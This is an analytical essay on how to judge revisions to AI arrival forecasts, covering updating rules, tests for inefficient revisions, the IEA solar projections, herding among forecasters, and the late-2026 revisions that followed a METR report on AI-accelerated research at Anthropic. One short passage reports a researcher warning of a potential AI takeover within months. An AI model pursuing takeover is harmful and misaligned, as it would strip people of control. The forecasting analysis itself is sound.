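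## Checking whether revisions look like responses to evidence

Many forecasters who expected too little from AI have since revised their forecasts, often several times in the same direction. A run of such revisions can look suspicious, because anyone who could predict the next revision should have made it already. That reasoning holds only for some forecasts, depending largely on whether the forecaster gave a probability or a date.

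### The average change should be zero

Take an event A with a fixed deadline, such as top-expert-dominating AI arriving by the end of 2035. A forecaster gives it probability p today and will give it probability q after seeing some evidence E. By the law of total expectation, p equals the average of the possible values of q, weighted by how likely each piece of evidence is:

p = P(A) = Σ P(E = e) × P(A | E = e) = E[q]

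E[q − p] = 0

Someone who expects, on average, to be at 40% next year should therefore be at 40% now. The rule restricts the average change, but one direction can still be more likely than the other. If someone is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to open the newspaper, their confidence will very probably rise by one point, but this is balanced by a 1% chance that it will fall by 99.

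The election example comes from *Predictable updating about AI risk*, a 2023 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about people who become more worried each time a better AI model appears, even though they expected better models. Writing when GPT-4 was new, he imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate should already be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But someone who can't yet picture a scary smart model might guess 20% instead of 50% for that case, which gives only 18%. If GPT-6 then turns out to be scary smart and they jump to 50%, they are reacting mostly to something they had predicted.

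Carlsmith found a similar mistake in his own work. He had published estimates of a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Together these implied a risk of only about 8% once the AI existed, and he realized he would be much more frightened of such AI than an 8% risk would warrant.

Timeline forecasts can go wrong in the same way. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2035, but would say 40% if AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. If they also think AI has a 50% chance of doing so within two years, their probability of AGI by 2035 should already be at least 20%.

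The rule also limits how far a forecaster can expect to move. The chance that a probability will ever grow to x times its present size is at most 1/x, because otherwise its average future value would be higher than its present one. A skeptic who puts AGI by 2035 at 5% should see at most a 50% chance of ever saying 10%, and at most a 10% chance of ever saying 50%. An analyst can ask whether the skeptic believes that. The same limit applies to someone who is 99% sure of an early date. They should see at most a 10% chance of ever dropping to 90%, since their 1% doubt would have to grow tenfold.

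Small, predictable increases are still possible. Katja Grace suggested the example of a boat on a river that probably has a waterfall two miles ahead. The passenger is 80% sure of the waterfall and thinks that one waterfall in ten is deadly, so they estimate an 8% risk of dying. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. The passenger expects to see no sign and to raise their estimate to 10%, but a jump to 50% would need more evidence. A forecaster can likewise expect their probability of AGI to rise slowly as possible obstacles fail to appear, as long as a major obstacle would lower it by much more.

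### Why a median can keep moving later

The rule doesn't hold for median arrival dates. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year that begins without it (a constant hazard). If the median is 20 years away, the yearly chance h satisfies (1 − h)²⁰ = 0.5, so h is about 3.4%. After a year without AGI, the median is still 20 years away, so the median date has moved from the end of 2046 to the end of 2047.

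| Forecast made at the end of | Median | Chance of AGI by the end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2046 | 50% |
| 2027 | 2047 | 48% |
| 2031 | 2051 | 41% |
| 2036 | 2056 | 29% |
| 2041 | 2061 | 16% |

A forecaster who says "20 years away" every year for 15 years may therefore be updating correctly. The probability in the last column falls every year too, but this is consistent with the rule because it also had a 3.4% chance each year of jumping to 100%.

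In this example, the median arrival date moves about four months later on average during 2027. AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving that year, which would bring the date forward by 19 years, and a 96.6% chance of not arriving, which would push it back by one. The mean arrival date, about 29 years away, doesn't change on average, but few forecasters publish a mean, and any chance that AGI never arrives makes it infinite.

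A small change of mind can also move a median by decades. If someone gives a 49% chance of AGI by 2035 and thinks that otherwise progress will stall until the 2080s, their median is in the 2080s. If encouraging news raised that 49% to 51%, their median would move almost 50 years earlier.

Before calling a drifting median irrational, an analyst should convert it into a probability for a fixed date. During 2025 the Metaculus median for general AI moved 28 months, from July 2031 to November 2033. If the yearly chance of general AI is assumed to be constant, the probability that it arrives by July 2031 fell from 50% to about 39%. A year passing without general AI would by itself have lowered that probability to 44%, so roughly half of the fall needs another explanation, such as disappointment with reasoning models. The split depends on the assumed yearly chance, and forecasters who expect that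 chance to rise should move their median by less than a year when a year passes without general AI.

### Two tests for a series of revisions

Given several successive probabilities for the same event and deadline, the simplest test is whether one revision predicts the next. In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), the economist William Nordhaus called a forecast weakly efficient if its revisions and errors are uncorrelated with its past revisions. He tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and in 50 of 51 tests the revisions were positively correlated. Forecasters who had just raised a number tended to raise it again, as if they were taking in the news a little at a time. If an AI forecaster has this habit, a reader can improve on the latest forecast by moving it further in the direction of the last revision.

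Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare how much forecasters change their minds with how much more certain they become. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, movement and the reduction in uncertainty are equal on average. The proof is short, because for a single revision from p to q the difference between them is

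(2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster knows the first factor before the evidence arrives, and the second averages zero.

For example, the chance of getting heads on both of two coin tosses starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.3125. If it lands tails, the probability drops to 0% immediately, for a movement of 0.0625. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty.

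Now take a forecaster whose probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 10% to 80% in four revisions.

| Revision | Squared change | Uncertainty afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 10% | | 0.09 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 20% to 35% | 0.0225 | 0.2275 |
| 35% to 60% | 0.0625 | 0.24 |
| 60% to 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Total movement is 0.135. A rational forecaster's uncertainty would, on average, have fallen by the same amount, but this forecaster's rose from 0.09 to 0.16. All four revisions also went in the same direction, so the path looks bad on Nordhaus's test too.

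These revisions still aren't enough to show that the forecaster updated irrationally. By the 1/x limit, a rational person at 10% can have up to a one-in-eight chance of reaching 80%. The total movement would be 0.175 if AGI then arrived by the deadline and 0.775 if it didn't. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a path starting at 10% and followed until the answer is known must have a movement above 1.64 before an analyst can reject rational updating at the usual 5% level. The threshold is high because it has to allow for every way evidence might arrive.

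One of their examples shows that a forecast can rise steadily without the forecaster making a mistake. A politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe in the remaining three weeks. The chance of a gaffe is 50% each week, so his chance of winning starts at 12.5%. If he makes none, it rises to 25%, 50% and finally 100%. Every revision is upward and the movement is three times the average for a rational forecaster, yet a forecaster who made no mistakes would see this path one time in eight. Someone who thought that AGI by 2035 required three separate breakthroughs would produce a similar path if the breakthroughs came one after another.

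Combining many paths makes the test much stronger. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 22 paths like the one in the table. But the paths have to be independent, and 22 people forecasting AGI over the same years are all reacting to the same model releases. If AI progress was surprising, they should all have moved their forecasts in the same direction.

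An analyst can get more independent evidence from a forecaster's record on many unrelated short-range questions. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who revised more than other forecasters on one question tended to do so on others. Excess movement is therefore partly a personal habit, and an analyst could check for it before trusting that person's revisions on AGI.

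The test misses some problems that matter for AI timelines. It detects a tendency to drift back toward 50%, but Augenblick and Rabin say other tests are better at finding a steady drift toward one answer. A revision that starts at 50% always passes, because 2p − 1 is zero. The first revision measured against a forecaster's own median date therefore can never fail. A forecaster who ignores all evidence and never changes a number also passes until the outcome is known.

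Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. An AI forecaster with both habits might move too far after a minor model release and not far enough after AI solved a famous mathematical problem. Correcting these mistakes would mean reversing the first revision and extending the second. The two patterns could partly cancel out in Nordhaus's test, so a correlation near zero doesn't prove that the forecaster updated well.

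### How a group can drift when news spreads slowly

A group's median can move steadily in one direction even if each member revises only once. Imagine a large group whose probabilities for AGI by 2035 are spread evenly between 0% and 40%. News comes out that justifies each member adding 30 points, but only a quarter of the group learns of it each year.

| Share of the group that has heard the news | Group median |
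|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One quarter | 27% |
| Half | 35% |
| Three quarters | 43% |
| All | 50% |

The median rises for four years in a row, and after the first year or two an outsider could predict the next increase. Nobody in the group has copied anyone else or misjudged the evidence.

Economists call this kind of delay an information rigidity. In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) developed a test for whether such delays explain why forecasts fail to use all available information. They found widespread signs of these delays in US and international data, including among professional forecasters, whose job is to follow the economy. Most AI researchers have jobs other than following AI progress, and a specialist in robotics may not have tried the latest coding model, so surveys of them are likely to show similar delays.

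A group's forecast may change slowly because evidence arrives slowly or because forecasters are slow to respond to it. To tell which, an analyst needs each person's series of forecasts. If individuals make occasional large revisions that don't predict their next ones, while the group's median shifts gradually, slowly arriving evidence is a good explanation. If individuals also shift gradually, they may be underreacting to evidence or following one another. Analysts can't use most AI surveys to check this, because the same people rarely take them twice.

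### Solar projections that kept rising

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has one of the best-known records of revising forecasts in a single direction. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* projects how much solar power the world will build. According to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, the 2010 edition projected 180 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity for 2024, a total the world reached in January 2015. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the main scenario in the 2018 edition had annual additions declining to 90 GW by 2035. The 2025 edition projected average additions of 540 GW a year through 2035, according to pv magazine, six times the 2018 figure.

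The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted these projections against actual installations in a famous chart. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest data, then drew a roughly flat line from there. The panelists who forecast METR's time horizon in 2026 may have done something similar, since their median started from the latest record but implied the older, slower growth rate.

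To test the agency's revisions, an analyst has to compare forecasts for the same target period. *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years* (Gabbatiss, 2022) does this with a separate series of IEA reports that covers all renewable power, including solar.

| Vintage | Capacity the IEA expected the world to add in 2022–26 | Change from the previous vintage |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,092 GW | |
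| 2021 | 1,496 GW | +37% |
| 2022 | 1,920 GW | +28% |

Two increases in a row are weak evidence, but these were part of a much longer run. Evans (2021), in *‘Exceptional new normal’*, reports that the IEA repeatedly raised its expectations for wind and solar over the previous decade. In May 2021 its forecast of that year's growth was 25% higher than it had been six months earlier. These forecasts do badly on Nordhaus's test, because a reader who knew only the past revisions could have guessed the direction of the next one. Augenblick and Rabin's test doesn't help here because, as they prove, any series of expected quantities, however erratic, can come from rational updating if the range of possible outcomes is wide enough. To apply their test, the analyst would also need to know how uncertain the agency was.

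The IEA defends the *Outlook* by saying that it doesn't make forecasts. IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* says the 2025 edition presents several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". In 2015 the agency's head, Fatih Birol, said the projections were based on the government support in place on the day the agency made them. "If the policies change, the numbers do change as well," he said, adding that a scenario with strong climate policies had got solar right.

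Some later revisions fit that explanation. Down To Earth attributed a much higher solar projection in 2019 to policy changes in China, India and the United States. Forecasts have also fallen when policy became less favorable. In 2025 the agency cut its forecast of US renewable growth by almost half after the government moved to end tax incentives early, according to the IEA's *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*. The agency also lowered its forecast for China, which was replacing fixed prices with auctions, and its global forecast fell slightly.

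But changes in policy can't explain the whole record. Koomey points out that the cost of solar panels has fallen by 20% to 25% each time cumulative production doubled. The world had about 500 GW of solar in 2018, and adding 100 GW a year for 20 years would bring that to 2,500 GW. That is more than two doublings, enough to cut costs by 40% or more, so it is hard to see why annual sales would stay flat. Koomey also asks why growth should stop at once if governments keep the policies that produced it. The IEA's own explanation in 2021 was that more Chinese projects than expected were going ahead without additional subsidies.

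The agency's errors were also concentrated in renewables. Researchers at LUT University in Finland, writing in pv magazine, reviewed every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 and found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for renewables, especially solar, were far too low. The researchers favor an energy system run entirely on renewables, but the installation figures support their finding on renewables. The defense also doesn't cover the renewables reports in the table, because the IEA calls those numbers forecasts.

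AI forecasters who assume that nobody will slow development can make the same defense as Birol. If a government imposes a pause and AGI arrives later than predicted, the forecast hasn't failed, because its condition didn't hold. The defense is fair only if the forecaster can say how much of each revision came from a change in the condition and how much from learning that the technology was advancing faster or slower than expected.

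Always adjusting the IEA's forecasts upward would be risky. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the agency, in its November 2026 outlook, still expects the world to add 3,600 GW of solar between 2026 and 2031. But *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that the agency lowered its forecast for renewables in China, the largest market, as solar installations there fell by 55%. Anyone who expected another increase because of the earlier record would have guessed the wrong direction for China two years in a row.

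## Checking whether forecasters are following one another

A group's forecasts can drift in one direction because news spreads slowly or because its members copy one another, and the median may look the same in both cases. But an analyst has up to ten separate judgments to rely on if ten forecasters each study the evidence and move their forecasts to 2028, and little more than one if nine of them moved because the first did.

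### Three reasons forecasts converge

Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen pulls their later estimate toward it, whether or not the number is informative. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

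Forecasters can also learn from one another. If a careful colleague expects AGI in 2030, a forecaster can reasonably move their own date partway toward 2030, because the colleague may have seen evidence the forecaster hasn't. If both have read the same papers, the forecaster should move less, because the colleague's date shows only how another person weighs them.

Reputational herding changes what people announce, even if it doesn't change what they believe. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein developed the standard model in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). Two managers decide, one after the other, whether to invest. Nobody knows which managers are able, including the managers themselves. Able managers receive real information, so they tend to reach the same conclusion, while the others receive noise and agree only by chance. Employers therefore treat agreement as a sign of ability,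 so the second manager may copy the first even when their own information points the other way.

A simplified example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a question has two possible answers. Half of all forecasters are skilled and see the same signal, which is right 75% of the time, while the other half guess at random. A reader who assumes that two forecasters are both reporting honestly would judge the second one as follows:

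| Second forecaster's answer | Chance of being able, if the two agreed | Chance of being able, if they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% | 50% |
| Wrong | 50% | 17% |

If both forecasters are wrong together, the second one's reputation stays at 50%. Being right alone doesn't raise it above that, and being wrong alone damages it badly. An AI forecaster who depends on grants or invitations may have a similar reason to stay close to the published medians.

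The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Private estimate | Whose number has an effect | What should reduce the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Moves | Anyone's, even an irrelevant number | Writing down an estimate before seeing the number |
| Learning | Moves | People with better information or records | Already knowing the other person's evidence |
| Reputational herding | May not move | People whose agreement readers will notice | Anonymous forecasts |

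### What copying does to a group's accuracy

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people see one another's estimates. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, six factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy. The students estimated each answer five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds they saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates, depending on the question.

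When students could see others' estimates, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's central estimate did not become much more accurate. The range narrowed so much that the true value was more often near its edge or outside it. The students also became more confident.

Copying can still help the people who do it. Suppose three forecasters say 2030, 2040 and 2050, then see one another's dates and change to 2038, 2040 and 2042. If the event happens in 2046, their typical error (the root mean square) has fallen from about ten years to about six, though their average is still 2040. But the new range no longer includes 2046, so a planner who took the narrower range as a sign of better knowledge would be worse off.

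No new evidence arrived between rounds of the experiment, so any convergence among the students had to come from social influence. AI forecasters, by contrast, may converge because they have all read the same news.

Trained scientists can converge on a wrong answer too. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared past measurements and recommended values of physical constants with later, more precise values to see how often the errors fell within the physicists' stated uncertainty. They found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors.

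The speed of light is the best-known example. The modern value is 299,792.458 kilometers per second.

| Vintage | Recommended value (km/s) | Actual error (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 299,796 ± 4 | 3.5 too high |
| 1941 | 299,776 ± 4 | 16.5 too low |

The 1941 value was worse than the 1929 one, although several newer measurements agreed with it. Raymond Birge, the physicist who recommended both values, later described how such agreement can arise. Experimenters look for faults in their equipment when their results are far from the accepted value, and stop once a result comes close. An AI forecaster could do the same by rechecking a model that gives 2060 but accepting one that gives 2030. The history of the constants doesn't prove that the physicists did this, since similar instruments can share a fault even if nobody knows the accepted value.

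### Anchors in questions about AI

People are easier to anchor when they have no firm estimate of their own, and many people have none for the risks of AI. In a comment on Schubert's essay, Yarrow Bouchard mentioned an AI survey result that differed by a factor of 750,000 depending on how the question was asked, which is the gap between 5% and 1 in 15 million.

The format of an answer can produce such gaps because it suggests a scale. Someone asked for a percentage may think of 1% as tiny, while someone completing "1 in ..." can easily write a million. This suggests that many respondents have no settled estimate to hold to when they see someone else's, although being influenced by the format isn't the same as copying another forecaster.

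The effect on dates is smaller but still large. For example, answers to the two forms of AI Impacts' HLMI question differed by 17 years. The low starting figure for revenue in the AI Digest survey may also have anchored responses.

It can be hard to tell anchoring from learning. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure, and METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects this is because its staff remembered earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. They may have learned from that research or anchored on it, and their answers would look the same either way.

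### How the AI Futures Project moved

The AI Futures Project is a good test case because it has published several revisions in a short time and explained them. The table shows the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Until November the project mainly reported dates for an automated coder, which is an easier milestone than a superhuman AI researcher.

| Vintage | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Change |
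|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 | Model 3 to 5 years later than its predecessor |
| April 2, 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About a year and a half earlier |
| August 16, 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | About half a year earlier |
| November 10, 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | At least a year earlier for Kokotajlo |

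The last change is between two comparable forecasts, because in August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. At the time, he was the team's most optimistic forecaster about the speed of progress.

The AI Futures Project attributed much of the December delay to its new model's assumption that AI would speed up AI research less in the period before coding was fully automated.

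In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues cited mostly new data. METR had revised its time-horizon measure, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

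They also admitted to giving a little weight to other people's views. Researchers they respected at AI companies kept predicting, "both in public and in private discussions", that AI would soon automate AI research. The team reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected such automation by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it. They also noted that many other researchers had longer timelines.

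In August, Kokotajlo made one of his estimates later by deferring to others. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* included a simple model of how much AI speeds up coding. It assumed that the speed-up minus one doubled at a steady rate, and predicted an automated coder when the speed-up reached 20 times. Kokotajlo thought coders were already working twice as fast, so the speed-up minus one had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings.

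Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo used five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought progress was slower. His calculation gave May 2028. With 3.5 months, it would have given November 2027, about six months earlier. His colleagues' views helped push his forecast later, so this case is evidence against the assumption that these forecasters only push one another toward earlier dates.

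### The METR report behind the November revision

Lifland and colleagues name METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days before their November forecast, as the biggest reason for that forecast.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

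METR's main public measure was an index combining many benchmark scores. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, central estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
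| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR rounded its conclusion to about twice the earlier rate and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI's own contribution explained about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

Readers can't check most of the case for these conclusions. According to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

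Trusting METR here can be reasonable, since its staff saw evidence that others could not. But everyone who does so relies on the same small team. If that team misread the redacted data, all the forecasts based on its report will be wrong in the same direction, as the physicists' values were.

### Why the project had thought this so unlikely

METR's central figures imply that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

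The low probability follows from what the project believed in August. An overall speed-up of 1.7 times requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026) works through the steps for a doubling of overall progress in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve about two to three times as fast as before.
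2. If labor and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the pace might take a speed-up of about ten times.

In August, Kokotajlo had estimated that coding alone was sped up two times. At his assumed growth rate, that figure would have reached only about 2.5 times by mid-November. Someone who believed that would have thought an overall speed-up of 1.7 times very unlikely. METR's report most directly contradicted the December assumption that had pushed the project's dates later.

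A surprising result can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 70% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who gave the speed-up a 4% chance before seeing the result should raise that to only 23%, while someone who started at 20% should move to 64%. The size of the project's revision makes sense only if its forecasters already doubted their model's 4% estimate, or thought METR's error rate was much lower than in this example.

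The project also tried a simple extrapolation of the recent pace, which gave July or September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Extending a trend in the share of Anthropic's research done by AI gave late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of their speed-up gave mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their old model that matched METR's figure of 1.7 times, the median was February 2027.

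Those results all depend heavily on evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Anthropic supplied the data behind METR's estimate, and its employees supplied the self-reports. It also publishes its own figures on how much research is done by AI, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If Anthropic is unusual, all these methods could give too early a date for the industry.

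### Who else revised, and why

The day after METR published its report, Cotra wrote that it was the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but had not taken part in the project or seen the redacted evidence. She thanked Greenblatt for help with the modeling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, four days before the AI Futures Project published its own update.

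Patel's change of mind followed on November 13, and he cited AI's progress in mathematics as well as METR's report.

Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, gave three days of talks on the situation and recorded an interview with Patel. In the interview, he predicted very rapid progress with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. Mowshowitz lists Christiano's predictions among the prominent reactions to METR's report. The warning doesn't show how many years Christiano revised his forecast by, because it describes what could happen rather than giving a median arrival date.

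Nextgov/FCW reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) links AI speeding up research to experts' new expectation that superintelligence could arrive as soon as the next year.

The four revisions or strong reactions within two weeks were connected, so they don't amount to four separate confirmations of METR's finding. Cotra and the AI Futures Project were both interpreting the same report and had read each other's work. Patel had help from a co-author of *AI 2027* and interviewed Christiano. Patel's argument from mathematics is the clearest example of evidence that did not come from METR.

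### Tadepalli's case that people overreacted

The writer Karthik Tadepalli first published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. Tadepalli (2026) withdrew much of that support on November 22 in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* and argued that people were updating too quickly.

His most important objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the increase it measured, but not faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. If experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, a model by Greenblatt implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even if AI gave researchers no additional help. That would account for roughly a quarter of the increase.

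Tadepalli expects that such growth did happen, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. In a follow-up post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he assumed that Anthropic increased experimental compute in proportion to AI's help, which lowers AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

He infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives, so actual spending figures could prove him wrong. AI would also have contributed indirectly if its help was the reason Anthropic bought more compute. The distinction still matters for a forecast because a company can run short of chips or money even if its models keep improving.

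Tadepalli also doubts the productivity figures that Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls, employees used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work, and the reported speedup reached 12 times in October 2026. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra pointed out that they roughly matched her calculation, which required a speedup of about ten times.

To test such claims, Tadepalli asked what a company would give up to keep its AI. In Greenblatt's model, the rate of software progress is proportional to

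labor^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If AI makes labor seven times as productive, as one of his earlier calculations required, a company would be better off losing 91% of its experimental compute than losing the AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to use the company's newest AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. Losing 30% of compute would reduce output to about 85% of its level (0.7^0.45 ≈ 0.85), so AI must be raising output by a factor of about 1.17. That requires labor to be only about 1.3 times as productive, which would make overall progress 10% to 12% faster.

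The OpenAI answers are also self-reports, but they come from a different company and compare new AI with older AI rather than with no AI. Still, the gap between 12 and 1.3 is large enough to show how much the answers depend on the question. Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple encourages high answers, and that people who say they are 12 times as productive would hesitate to say "1,100% more productive". In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had itself warned that it is hard to get calibrated answers from surveys like these.

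Two of Tadepalli's other objections concern what Anthropic's acceleration would mean if it is real. METR studied progress toward automating AI research, but automated research might not quickly lead to AI that outdoes top experts in every field. Someone who expects a shortage of data in other fields to slow that step learns nothing new about it from METR. Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind's public models had caught up with its rivals', although its reported research automation looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. That counts against the idea that AI's help with research now decides which company leads, but DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

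Finally, he calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Some people wrote that METR's results made them feel physically ill. A forecaster who reacts that strongly to signs of acceleration should also move their forecast noticeably later when there is good evidence of the opposite, such as a survey that implies AI is helping much less. Tadepalli himself moved his forecast in both directions within a month.

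### Mowshowitz's case that people were catching up

Mowshowitz thinks the report should not have surprised anyone who had been paying attention. He writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that he made only minor updates because he had already made the major ones. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

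Nine days later, Mowshowitz described many of the revisions as people "fixing their failure to update previously". If he is right, a sudden revision may be a correct but overdue response to evidence that arrived gradually. News would then have spread slowly among forecasters, many of whom noticed it only when METR's report came out.

The numbers partly support him. Adding recent internal models to the earlier data raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, too small a change to justify moving a forecast by a year or more. But METR, an outside evaluator, had also looked at internal data and agreed that progress was faster. Someone who had discounted Anthropic's claims as marketing therefore had a good reason to move their forecast in November rather than in September.

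People who update late can still go too far, and Mowshowitz worries that some did. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, so he disagrees with the AI Futures Project about the most likely outcome, though he thinks most people moved in the right direction. Tadepalli is more skeptical about what METR measured, but his objections are also compatible with a real acceleration. He thinks AI helped Anthropic's researchers more than the OpenAI survey implies, but not that much more.

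### Checks an analyst can make

The most useful check is to compare private forecasts with public ones. If forecasters privately submit a date before they see anyone else's, the analyst can measure how far they change it afterward. A change in a second private forecast is evidence of learning or anchoring, while a change that appears only in public suggests concern for reputation. Organizers of an expert panel could easily run this test by showing the group median to a random half of the members.

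Few AI forecasters keep such records. The company researchers Kokotajlo and colleagues mention made the same predictions in public and in private, which is some evidence against reputational herding. But private conversations aren't anonymous, and researchers may want to impress their colleagues too.

An analyst can also check whether a revision followed new data or a peer's announcement. This can be hard to tell, as in November, when the AI Futures Project published five days after METR and four days after Cotra. The earlier Opus 5.5 estimate is more informative because it gave people similar data before the revisions began. Forecasters who saw it in September but revised only after several peers did in November should be able to say what METR's publication added.

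Revisions in both directions are a good sign only if the forecaster sometimes moves against the crowd. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines in 2025 and shortened them in 2026, so it doesn't have a fixed habit of shortening them. But in 2025 the Metaculus median also moved later, and of the forecasters that FutureSearch tracks, all who revised in early 2026 shortened their timelines. The project may have been responding to the same evidence as other forecasters, or it may have been following them. Tadepalli's reversal is easier to interpret because he revised in the opposite direction from most of his peers, soon after they had revised.

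Before counting how many forecasters agree, an analyst should trace each forecast to its evidence and count shared sources once. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and thinks METR's report is three times as likely if that happens as if it doesn't. The report raises their odds from 1:3 to 1:1, or 50%. Two respected forecasters then revise their forecasts because of the same report. If the first person treats each revision as new evidence of the same strength, their odds rise to 9:1, or 90%.

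The correct figure would stay at 50% if Cotra's calculation and the AI Futures Project's modeling had added nothing of their own. They did add something, so they deserve some weight, but much less than two more investigations inside Anthropic would. A similar assessment of another company by a different team would deserve more weight than another dozen forecasts based on METR's.

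## Using a cautious forecast in a policy decision

Two forecasts of advanced AI can differ by ten years and still support the same policy. To check whether they do, an official can convert each forecast into a probability that advanced AI will arrive in the period when the decision would make a difference.

### A procedure for reading the forecast

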